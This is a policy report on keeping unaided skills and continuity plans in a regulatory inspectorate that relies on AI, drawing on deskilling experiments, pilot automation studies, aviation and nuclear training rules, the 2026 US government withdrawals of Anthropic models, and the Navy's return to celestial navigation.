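Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, but they cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%.

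That gap overstates the effect because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since weak participants could pass with the AI's help. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant.

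How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups started at a similar level, but people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

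A quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to forget fractions. Participants who had the AI missed some practice, and in the first experiment they also gave up on problems more often. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, whereas a reviewer has professional reasons to persist. The experiments are therefore better evidence about learning a task than about losing a skill built up over decades, and are most relevant to recruits.

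*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested whether feedback could make people rely less on an assistant's answers. It concludes that such designs may preserve learning, but that getting people to do better than if they had never had AI remains a challenge. Reviewers in the inspectorate might benefit similarly from recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. They do nearly all their work with AI, so a small change in how they use it could matter as much as a few more unaided cases, though nobody has shown that it does.

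### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors or inspectors. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. They tested hand skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls, separately from thinking skills, such as working out where the aircraft is and noticing a failed instrument.

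The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and other flight guidance switched off, yet most flew the assigned courses, speeds and altitudes without serious error. Most mistakes were in holding speed.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. They could operate the old radio equipment, but many lost track of what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without any of the errors the researchers counted.

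The pilots also struggled with failed instruments. When the researchers made one altimeter lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, all but one pilot slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined. But their results match those of an older experiment that did measure change. By their account, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in a study published in 1971, trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots had kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

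Case review depends almost entirely on thinking skills. A reviewer has to keep track of which claims she has checked, decide which record to ask for next, and notice when two documents contradict each other. If the pilots are a guide, these skills fade first, possibly within months. Just as the pilots could still tune the radios, a reviewer can still open the files and fill in the forms, so she may not notice the loss.

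Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that people might keep their skills by following the automation's work closely, but they doubt whether anyone can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

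### What aviation requires and what it only recommends

US airlines must train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand. Section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Pilots*) lists slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, an instrument departure and arrival, recovery from an upset (an extreme attitude or speed) and recovery from a bounced landing. Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall with an instructor. They must complete all this training satisfactorily in an advanced simulator every 24 months, or every 36 for the bounced landing. An airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve another method for up to a year at a time.

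No such rule requires pilots to practise flying by hand on ordinary flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, encourages airlines to let them practise, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It leaves the decision to the captain, who has to weigh the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience.

The circular also tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they rest on validated scientific evidence. This advice dates back at least to 2016, when FAA's *Recommendation 16-9* stated that its committee knew of no evidence for any specific target. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) repeated the warning. Pilots are among the most closely studied professionals in the world, and there is still no agreed figure for how much practice they need,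 so an inspectorate would be guessing at any number it wrote into its own rules.

In its circular, the FAA warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand in tests are "well-known and repetitive" and may not measure their true skill. Pilots know, for example, that they will have to land on one engine, so they can prepare for it. The FAA suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight guidance, automatic thrust or directions from air traffic control.

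European guidance is more cautious. In its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. But it notes that the FAA's circular suggests extensive manual flying in normal operations, and it asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. Neither document is binding. According to the bulletin, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

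Global regulators have the same worry. A 2019 working paper from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, called for recommendations on how pilots can maintain their manual skills. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that a working group has since found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand flying. The group also found that training and guidance had not kept pace with cockpit technology.

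Pilots may avoid manual flying even when they are allowed to practise it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Thirty percent admitted knowing little about how well their own pilots could fly by hand. One respondent said pilots avoid manual flying because they fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations, and "they don't want to show up as being the bad guys." Another said inexperienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. These individual remarks from a small survey do not show how common the fear is. But the European bulletin recommends using the same kind of monitoring to track the effects of manual flying, which could discourage the practice it is meant to support.

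Unaided reviewers could easily develop the same fear. Their cases take two and a half times as long, other people check their findings, and some cases are planted. If their mistakes end up in their appraisals, they will find reasons to avoid unaided work or quietly ask a chatbot for help.

### What inspectors must do now

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists four areas of competence for inspectors: the law and regulatory process, technical expertise, regulatory practice, and personal effectiveness. New inspectors start with a basic programme. Under a newer scheme organised around critical tasks, a supervisor who sees gaps in a trainee's knowledge can require formal courses, which follow the agency's usual rules on attendance and exams.

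Qualified inspectors must take refresher and continuing training to stay qualified. The NRC has separate provisions for maintaining and restoring the proficiency of inspectors of nuclear fuel facilities. The agency's inspector general, NRC OIG (2025), called refresher training essential for keeping skills up to date and made three recommendations for better managing, tracking and monitoring the qualification programmes.

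NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) lists three purposes: to define the training and qualification requirements, to establish refresher and continuing training, and to evaluate whether the programme works. None of these is to test whether an inspector can do the job without AI. Bank supervisors, patent offices and aviation authorities qualify their examiners under other rules, so the NRC's aims don't show what regulators in general require. Section 121.423 is a closer model for a test of unaided work because it requires airline pilots to show at set intervals that they can work with the automation off, but it doesn't apply to the officials who inspect airlines.

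An agency could add unaided work to an existing system like the NRC's, but it should check the transitional rules. At the NRC, reactor inspectors who qualified before a new post-qualification training requirement took effect need only consider the training, unless the requirement specifically says otherwise. If an unaided-work rule followed that default, it would exempt the people who learned the job before AI and have the most skill to lose.

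### A model requirement

A recurrency requirement obliges people to practise or be retested at set intervals to stay qualified. Here it should protect unaided proficiency, the tested ability to do a task to standard without AI. The table sets out a recurrency requirement for the inspectorate and shows how little evidence supports its numbers.

| Element | Starting rule | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
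| Practice | Six or seven live unaided cases a year, mostly in pairs, with no gap over four months | The number of cases comes from the size of the hold-out, not from evidence about skill. The gap comes from one study of pilots. |
| Test | Once a year, 20 short tasks from files the reviewer has never seen | No evidence for the interval. US airline pilots repeat most of their manual manoeuvres every 24 months. |
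| Pass mark | 13 out of 20, with one retest on new tasks | Arithmetic, based on assumed levels of ability |
| Speed | No pass mark, but the continuity plan uses the hours that live cases actually take | Direct measurement |
| Return after absence | One supervised case after four months without unaided work, and the full test after 24 months | Both intervals borrowed from aviation |
| Recruits | Pass the same test before using AI, after about 30 supervised cases | No evidence for the number of cases |

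The requirement should cover tasks that the AI now does and that the office would still have to do in an outage. In the inspectorate, these are finding the evidence in the original records, spotting contradictions, deciding what to ask for next, judging how serious a breach is and writing a finding that can survive an appeal. Reviewers who still interview witnesses themselves every week do not need to be tested on interviewing.

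The 320 cases in the hold-out already give each reviewer six or seven a year, so this practice requires no extra work. Doing the cases in pairs, over two or three days, gives the reviewer some time to get back into the habit of searching for herself, though this is a guess based on the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. Longer blocks might work better, but with so few cases they would leave more than four months between blocks.

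**Unseen cases.** The test tasks should vary in kind as well as in detail, since rehearsing familiar failures did not help the pilots. One task might contain a safety certificate older than the factory it covers, another two laboratory reports with the same serial number, and a third nothing wrong. At 20 minutes each, 20 tasks would take each reviewer most of a working day, or about 330 hours a year for the whole office, plus the time to write them. Everyone should sit the test on the same day so that no one hears about the tasks beforehand.

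Whole planted cases are a more realistic test, but they are a poor way to judge individuals. If the 50 reviewers share 100 planted cases, each gets two, and a reviewer who normally finds 66% of planted breaches will miss both about one time in nine. Planted cases are better for tracking the whole office, although 100 of them will reliably reveal only a year-to-year drop of nearly 20 percentage points or more.

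**Pass marks.** Suppose a competent reviewer gets three-quarters of the short tasks right and one who has lost her skill gets half right. With a pass mark of 13, the competent reviewer fails the first test about 10% of the time and fails both the test and the retest about 1% of the time. The weaker reviewer passes the first test 13% of the time and passes at least one of the two about 25% of the time. A longer test would better distinguish the two reviewers.

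The office has to replace these assumed abilities with its own staff's scores, and it should collect those scores now. If it waits five years and sets the pass mark at what its average reviewer can do then, any decline in reviewers' skills over those years will lower the pass mark.

Reviewers who fail twice can keep doing AI-assisted work, but they need extra practice with a supervisor and should not contribute to the benchmark or count towards the fallback until they pass. If 10 of the 50 reviewers failed, the office could promise to close 6,400 cases in a year-long outage instead of 8,000. The director should treat this as information about her plan, not as a reason to discipline anyone. Mistakes on live unaided cases should also stay out of appraisals, or reviewers will have the same reason to avoid practice as pilots who fear what their flight data will show.

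A reviewer can pass the test and still have become slow, so the office should update the continuity plan each year using the hours reviewers spend on live cases without AI. Only an outage drill can show whether reviewers could also reach their files if the systems went down.

**Return after absence.** The FAA advises airlines to set out how pilots regain their manual skills after short and long absences. For reviewers, absence should include time spent working only with AI. A reviewer who has used AI every day for five months has gone as long without unaided work as a colleague returning from five months of parental leave.

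The director can also test whether six or seven cases a year is enough. She could randomly assign half of her reviewers to do four unaided cases a year and the other half nine, which keeps the total close to 320, and compare their test scores after two years. With 25 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 14 points, she would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. If the groups did equally well, she could reduce the practice, though the trial might have missed a smaller loss. Several offices could detect smaller differences by pooling their results, and would begin to provide the evidence that the FAA's committee could not find.

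### Recruits who never worked without AI

Practice can maintain a skill only in someone who already has it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that the straightforward remedy for lost skill is to restore the practice that AI displaced, and that the loss is easy to see because earlier results exist for comparison. A recruit who has used AI since her first day has no earlier results and no practice to restore. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that, although pilots kept their hand-flying skills because they had once mastered them, the finding may not hold for pilots whose training puts less emphasis on those skills.

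Recruits are also the people AI helps most, so managers will want to give it to them first. In the Norwegian trial, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend prioritising it for trainees and doctors early in their careers. That may be right for patients today, but even these doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it did not test people who learn with AI from the start. The fraction experiments suggest that beginners who can ask for the answer will often do so and learn less.

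The inspectorate should therefore have recruits learn the work without AI and start using it once they pass the test. It might plan 30 supervised cases for each recruit. Beginners are slow, so at 15 hours a case this would take each recruit 450 hours, more than a quarter of the first year. With five recruits a year, it takes about 1,650 hours more than doing the same 150 cases with AI at 4 hours each. That is roughly one full-time post, not counting the supervisors' time. The inspectorate should adjust the number of cases according to the test results. Offices can work out such numbers, as researchers have for colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that puts the experience needed for adequate detection at 325 examinations of men and 539 of women.

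Supervisors are harder to replace. If five of the 50 reviewers leave each year, longest-serving first, nobody who learned the job before AI will remain after ten years. Before then, the office can have reviewers with that experience train the first recruits, and can record how they work through a file. It should choose a few difficult cases and have them explain at each step what they looked at, what they expected to find and why they kept looking.

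## Planning for the loss of AI tools

Reviewers who can work without AI still need someone to decide which cases come first and a way to reach the files. A continuity plan is a written and rehearsed plan for keeping essential functions going during a disruption, and it must settle both matters before the AI becomes unavailable. US government orders cut off AI models at short notice twice in 2026.

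### The withdrawals of 2026

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, report that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* reports that the whole government had six months, and NASA planned on that basis. Agencies therefore began without a shared understanding of the deadline.

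Some agencies acted within days. Reuters reported on 2 March that the Treasury, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and the mortgage companies FHFA regulates, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were ending all use. The table combines these reports with FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

| Body | Response | Replacement |
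|---|---|---|
| FHFA | Announced an end to all use by 2 March | None announced |
| Treasury | Announced an end to all use on 2 March | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok on trial |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Shut off staff access by 2 March | ChatGPT and Gemini, which staff already had |
| FDA, part of HHS | Began moving its assistant Elsa off Claude, with both models available at first | Gemini |
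| State Department | Began removing Claude from its internal chatbot | Other models already in the chatbot |
| Office of Personnel Management | Stopped shortly after the order | None announced for a tool still on trial |
| NASA | Planned to meet a six-month deadline | Unclear for two chatbots |

None of these bodies described a return to manual work. The change was small for the Treasury because it used Claude mainly for coding, by about 100 engineers. A spokesman told FedScoop that the move had "proceeded easily". According to Inman (2026), the FHFA announced no immediate change to mortgage underwriting policies.

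The FDA's case is more informative, because its staff used Claude in the reviews themselves. One anonymous employee told NOTUS that nothing could replace Claude for serious scientific work and that the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year of training reviewers to write prompts. The employee already had access to Gemini and rated Claude far more useful, but this was before Gemini became Elsa's main model. The agency still launched Elsa 4.0 in May, so losing a supplier did not reduce its reliance on AI.

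The agencies were less prepared than their quick switches suggest. HHS did not tell its divisions' technology chiefs to work out which of their systems depended on Anthropic, and what could replace them, until after the order.

The courts then reversed much of the ban. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked it on 26 March but delayed her order for seven days to allow an appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA) had removed Anthropic from the government's main purchasing schedule on the day of the president's order. It reversed that decision on 3 April (GSA, 2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that on 27 August Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures. She found that the measures unlawfully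 punished the company for its speech and denied it due process, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Within seven months, Claude had been forbidden, allowed again and then treated differently across parts of one government. A continuity plan has to cover a supplier whose status keeps changing, as well as one that disappears.

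The second withdrawal was more abrupt. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its other models kept working, so customers could switch to an older one.

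The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US Commerce Secretary also confirmed the change, Fortune (2026) reports. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it. An office that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it without notice for nearly three weeks. If the inspectorate had worked entirely by hand during that time, its backlog would have grown by about 600 cases.

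### Kansas courts on paper

The Kansas state courts had a longer outage and no backup system to switch to. On 12 October 2023 a cyberattack led them to take their computer systems offline, including electronic filing and case management. Courts went back to paper in 104 of the state's 105 counties, all except Johnson County, the most populous, which ran its own system. The systems started to return about two months later, and restoration continued into January 2024. The judiciary asked the legislature for about $2.6 million to cover recovery and better security.

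The manual fallback succeeded in keeping the courts open, but clerks then had to enter weeks of paper filings into the restored systems on top of their normal work. The attack disabled ordinary software rather than AI, and in 2023 judges and clerks still knew how to decide and process a case without either. After ten years of using AI to read its files, an office could not count on its staff still knowing how to work without it.

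If the inspectorate lost its AI for three months, it would close about 2,000 cases by hand and postpone 3,000. Once the AI was back, clearing the postponed cases would take 12,000 hours. If all the reviewers worked 10% overtime, they would need a year and a half to catch up. Typing up the 2,000 manual cases, at half an hour each, would take another 1,000 hours.

### What the rules require

The main US guide to continuity planning is the *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It advises state and local governments, companies and others, while separate directives bind federal agencies. FEMA warns that a plan for recovering computer systems does not replace a continuity plan, because it does not explain how the organisation will do its essential work while those systems are down.

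Australia's AI standard for government is binding on agencies. Statement 33 requires them to develop, test and regularly review plans that keep critical systems running during disruptions. It does not mention working without AI, so an agency could comply by arranging for a second AI system.

In the United States, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on AI use, M-25-21, requires agencies to monitor high-impact uses, train the people who oversee them and provide a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these minimum practices, unless it has a waiver. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by securing the right to move their data. The minimum practices do not apply to triage tools that agencies class as lower-risk.

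The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in courts, policing and public benefits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be resilient against faults, which can include having backup plans. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

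An office could meet all these requirements by being able to switch off its AI tools, even if it had no way to do the work afterwards. None of the requirements sets a number of cases that people must be able to handle without AI, so the director has to set it herself.

### Essential functions and hidden dependencies

A planner starts with the work that cannot wait. FEMA recommends judging each function by how long it can stop before serious harm results and by who else depends on it. It also suggests sorting functions into a few tiers rather than ranking them all, since priorities shift with circumstances. Ploughing snow, for example, is essential only in winter. Some legal duties, such as making services accessible to disabled people, continue whatever happens.

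Next she traces a case from its arrival to the final letter and notes which steps use AI. Official lists of AI uses are a poor guide. FedScoop found Claude or Anthropic in the 2025 lists of about half of 20 agencies, but the Treasury's list didn't mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude to investigate security incidents through a product from Andesite AI, which reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The inspectorate's contract may likewise name only the first company in such a chain. The director should make suppliers disclose the models and cloud services they rely on, and tell her when these change.

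The office also has to know what would stop working along with the AI. If the AI sorts incoming complaints, an outage would leave reviewers with unsorted complaints as well as slower reviews. If staff log in to the archive through the AI assistant, they would lose access to the archive too.

### Deciding beforehand which cases will wait

Working by hand, the inspectorate's 50 reviewers have time for 8,000 of its 20,000 cases a year. If they took cases in order of arrival, 60% of the most urgent ones would wait with the rest. With 2,000 urgent cases a year, that is 100 a month. The director can avoid this by agreeing an order of priority in advance, perhaps like this:

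| Tier | Cases a year | Longest acceptable delay | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger to people, or a legal deadline | 2,000 | 2 working days | Review all, taking 20,000 hours a year |
| Complaints, and firms with a recent serious breach | 5,000 | 1 month | Review all, taking 50,000 hours a year |
| Other cases chosen for review | 9,000 | 6 months | Postpone |
| Routine renewals | 4,000 | 1 year | Postpone, extending permits where the law allows |

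The first two tiers leave 10,000 of the 80,000 available hours. The director could spend half of these on 500 cases drawn at random from the postponed tiers, so that firms in those tiers still face some chance of a review. The other half would allow 15 minutes to sort each incoming case by hand. The director should therefore promise 7,500 completed cases a year, or 625 a month, rather than 8,000.

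Even that assumes all 50 reviewers are fit to work without AI tools. If 10 had failed their yearly proficiency test, the office could complete only 3,400 of the 5,000 second-tier cases, and the director would need to bring in reservists or allow longer delays.

The priority tiers must be based on facts a clerk can see in the incoming papers, such as the type of hazard, the filing date or an injury. A rule that puts cases with the highest AI risk scores first would fail when the scores stopped arriving. Reviewers could use a saved copy of last month's scores during a short outage, but it would not cover new complaints, and nobody should use it if the AI itself is under suspicion.

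Postponing cases is a policy choice as well as an administrative one. If renewals wait a year, some unsafe firms keep their permits longer, and a few honest new ones can't open. Before an outage, while no firm knows whether it will be at the back of the queue, the director should have her minister or board approve the order in which cases will be handled. She may also need a change in the law to extend permits or deadlines.

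### Triggers, authority and access to files

FEMA distinguishes between active triggers, when a leader decides to start the plan, and passive triggers, when the plan starts because agreed conditions have been met and no leader is available. The inspectorate could make half a working day without AI a passive trigger. Until then, reviewers could bring forward cases from the hold-out, which they have to review without AI anyway. The director would decide whether to start the plan after a supplier's notice of withdrawal, a court order, or a benchmark result that misses the threshold she should already have set.

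The plan should list the positions that can decide to suspend the AI, in order of succession. FEMA recommends at least three successors for each leadership role, ideally with one working in a different place. It would also help to give this power to someone whose performance targets do not depend on the number of cases closed.

Reviewers then need the files. FEMA treats information separately from the equipment people use to reach it, because an office can lose one and keep the other. It advises organisations to keep their own protected data in case a commercial service fails, and to place printed copies of essential records where staff will need them. Printing every file for 20,000 cases would be impractical, so the inspectorate could instead copy its case register and original documents each night to a server that its AI supplier does not run, in formats that ordinary software can open.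 It needs paper copies of only the urgent cases, the order of priority, blank forms and contact details.

An office can also arrange for others to take over some of its work. FEMA calls this devolution when legal authority moves with the work. It also says an alternate site should be far enough away to escape the disaster that closed the main one. When an AI tool fails, the backup office's supplier matters more than its distance, because an inspectorate that uses the same model will lose review capacity at the same time.

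### Is a second supplier enough?

The events of 2026 support the view that an office mainly needs a second AI supplier. HHS staff could move to ChatGPT or Gemini at once, and a source told FedScoop that the order had shown the State Department was right to build its chatbot on several models. If the inspectorate had a backup tool that took 5 hours a case instead of 4, its 50 reviewers could close 16,000 cases a year, twice as many as by hand, and the backlog would grow by about 330 cases a month instead of 1,000.

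If an office loses a single supplier, switching to a second one is clearly the better first response. The office should keep a contract, security approval and trained users ready for the second supplier's tool, and send it some live cases each month to check that it works. But a second supplier does not help if a cyberattack takes down the office's own network, as in Kansas. It may not help if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, or if a court order or new law restricts a whole class of AI use.

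A second supplier also gives only partial protection against errors. Leading models from different companies tend to fail on the same cases, so the replacement may repeat the mistake that made the office give up the first tool. The office also starts with little evidence of how the replacement performs in its own work. With a hold-out of 320 cases a year, the office could need more than a year to find out whether the new tool misses many more breaches than people do, though planted cases can give an earlier warning. Until the office has that evidence, only reviewers who can work unaided can check the replacement, so switching suppliers makes them more important for a while.

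### When the AI has been wrong for weeks

FEMA's planning method focuses on what an organisation has lost, whatever the cause. This works well for an outage, because a contract dispute and a power cut both leave an oversight body without its AI tool, and neither makes the cases it has already closed less reliable. But if the body stops using the tool because staff no longer trust it, the cause matters, because cases already closed with its help may be wrong.

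Suppose the inspectorate discovers the supplier's bad update after six weeks. In that time reviewers have closed about 2,300 cases with AI and cleared about 2,170 of them. They have missed about 92 serious breaches in the cleared cases, twice the usual number. Reviewing the cleared cases again by hand would take 21,700 hours, or more than three months of the whole office's time, during which nobody would look at new cases.

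The manual team also needs an order of priority for old cases. About 217 of the cleared cases belong to the most urgent tier, and 50 reviewers could redo them in five or six working days. The team could then draw 300 of the rest at random. At this miss rate, it should find about 13 breaches, which may be enough to show what kind of case the AI was getting wrong. Reviewers would reopen the other cases of that kind first. They could also use an older model or another supplier's tool to screen the remaining files for possible breaches, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that there was no breach.

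False reports of breaches can be more urgent than missed breaches, because innocent firms may already be paying penalties. If the update made the AI report breaches that had not happened, the office should pause penalties in the roughly 140 cases where it found a breach, and tell the firms without waiting for them to appeal.

All this work uses the same 80,000 hours a year as new cases. The plan should say that the office may have to postpone part of the second tier during a suspension to make time for it.

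Reviewers will also encounter the AI's errors in material that looks like ordinary office records, such as summaries, translated letters, risk ratings and last month's inspection reports. They can set this material aside only if the office has recorded which AI model and version was used on each case, and on what date. Without that record, the director would not know when the six weeks of errors began and might have to reopen a whole year of cases.

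### Drills and the 72-hour test

FEMA separates testing, which checks that equipment and procedures work, from exercises, in which people carry out the plan. An office could restore a backup file successfully in a test, then discover during an exercise that nobody knows who opens the post. FEMA also advises tracking every fault until someone fixes it and reviewing the plan regularly, ideally once a year.

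Under one proposed standard, an institution should be able to run without AI for 72 hours, under stress and at short notice. Its supporters would measure how long people take to regain control, how many errors they make and how many staff have taken part in a drill. The standard clearly makes sense for a chemical plant or a hospital, where people have to act within minutes. It also replaces a vague promise of human control with a test outsiders can observe.

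A 72-hour test is too easy for an inspectorate, because most cases can wait three days and an office could pass by reviewing almost nothing. If the clock started on Friday evening, the test would include only one working day. Real outages have also lasted much longer than 72 hours. The AI withdrawal of June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, and the Kansas courts worked on paper for months. The standard should therefore specify how much work the office must complete. For example, it could require the office to finish every urgent case within two working days, complete at least 110 cases over three working days, and find the usual share of planted breaches.

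A three-day drill without AI would use 1,200 reviewer hours, enough for 120 unaided cases or 300 with AI. The drill need not greatly reduce the number of cases completed that year, because the inspectorate already plans 320 unaided cases a year for its hold-out. It could do about 100 of them during the drill, two for each reviewer, along with some urgent cases that arrive that week. The other 220 should stay spread over the year, because a bad AI update in another month would otherwise go unnoticed. For safety, someone outside the drill could run the AI on the urgent cases after the reviewers have sealed their findings.

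The drill should block the AI and all file access that depends on it. Only asking reviewers not to use the assistant would not reveal that the archive's search box depends on it too. The director should also leave some details unannounced, such as the date of the drill or the absence of the person who normally makes the decisions.

The inspectorate could have one team of five work without AI for a month each year. A short drill would miss the problems that arise in the fifth week, when the saved case list is out of date and people are tired. The team would close about 67 cases instead of 167, and the director would learn whether the 10-hour figure holds for longer than a few days. The distrust scenario needs a separate exercise, perhaps an afternoon in which managers receive a false report of a six-week error and have to list the affected cases.

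### Bringing the AI back

An AI tool may have changed by the time access is restored. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a safety filter that it said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding work. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tool that passed the inspectorate's tests in May could therefore behave differently in July under the same name. The office should test a restored tool on planted cases before any reviewer relies on it, even after a simple outage.

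The office can also test the restored AI on cases that people closed during the outage, because the AI did not influence those findings. A month of manual work produces about 625 such cases. The office can run the AI on them without showing anyone its answers, then have an adjudicator review any differences between its answers and the original findings. Most of these cases come from the urgent tiers, so only the 40 or so drawn at random from the postponed cases can show how the AI performs on routine work.

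FEMA recommends bringing functions back in phases, in order of priority, and assigning the return to a manager who has no other role in the continuity plan, since whoever is running the manual work will be busy with it. In the inspectorate, that manager might restore the AI first for the postponed renewals, where a mistake does the least harm, and keep people on the urgent cases until the tests are complete.

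The backlog will make this hard. After a one-month outage, 1,000 cases are waiting, and reviewing them at 4 hours each will take 4,000 hours that the office doesn't have. Managers will be tempted to let reviewers approve the AI's drafts after a quick look, before anyone knows how well the restored tool works. The director should obtain money for overtime or temporary staff as part of the plan. If she cannot, she should close some of the lowest-tier cases without a review and record publicly that nobody checked them.

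## Fallbacks that were dropped and brought back: navigation without GPS

Few oversight bodies have used AI long enough to drop their manual methods and then want them back. The US Navy has done this with celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. It stopped teaching the method once the Global Positioning System (GPS) worked far better, and started again when it became worried that an enemy could jam or hack the electronics.

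At any moment, a given star is directly above one point on Earth, which the navigator looks up in an almanac. She measures the star's angle above the horizon with a sextant. The ship is 60 nautical miles from that point for each degree the star is short of directly overhead. If the star is 50 degrees above the horizon, it is 40 degrees short of overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 40 × 60 = 2,400 nautical miles around that point. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross, which are usually so far apart that the choice is obvious. She also needs an accurate clock, because an error of four seconds can shift the result by a nautical mile.

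Ryan Rogers, an Academy instructor, says in AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* that a skilled navigator can find a position to within about 1.5 miles. GPS is accurate to within feet. Another source quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* says even a skilled navigator may be off by several miles. Either margin of error is acceptable in mid-ocean but not near a reef.

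### How the Navy lost the skill

The table combines dates from AP, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*, and O'Donnell and Chlaupek's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025). Quartermasters are the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | The Navy stops inspecting ships on the skill and drops it from quartermasters' exams |
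| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its full course but keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | The Navy's officer training units at universities stop teaching it |
| 2006 | Training in the fleet ends, and the Academy drops its remaining lessons |
| 2011 | Training returns for ships' navigators |
| 2015 | The Academy adds three hours of theory |
| 2016 | Planned start of new training for enlisted sailors |
| 2017 | Basic topics return to courses for junior surface officers and quartermasters |

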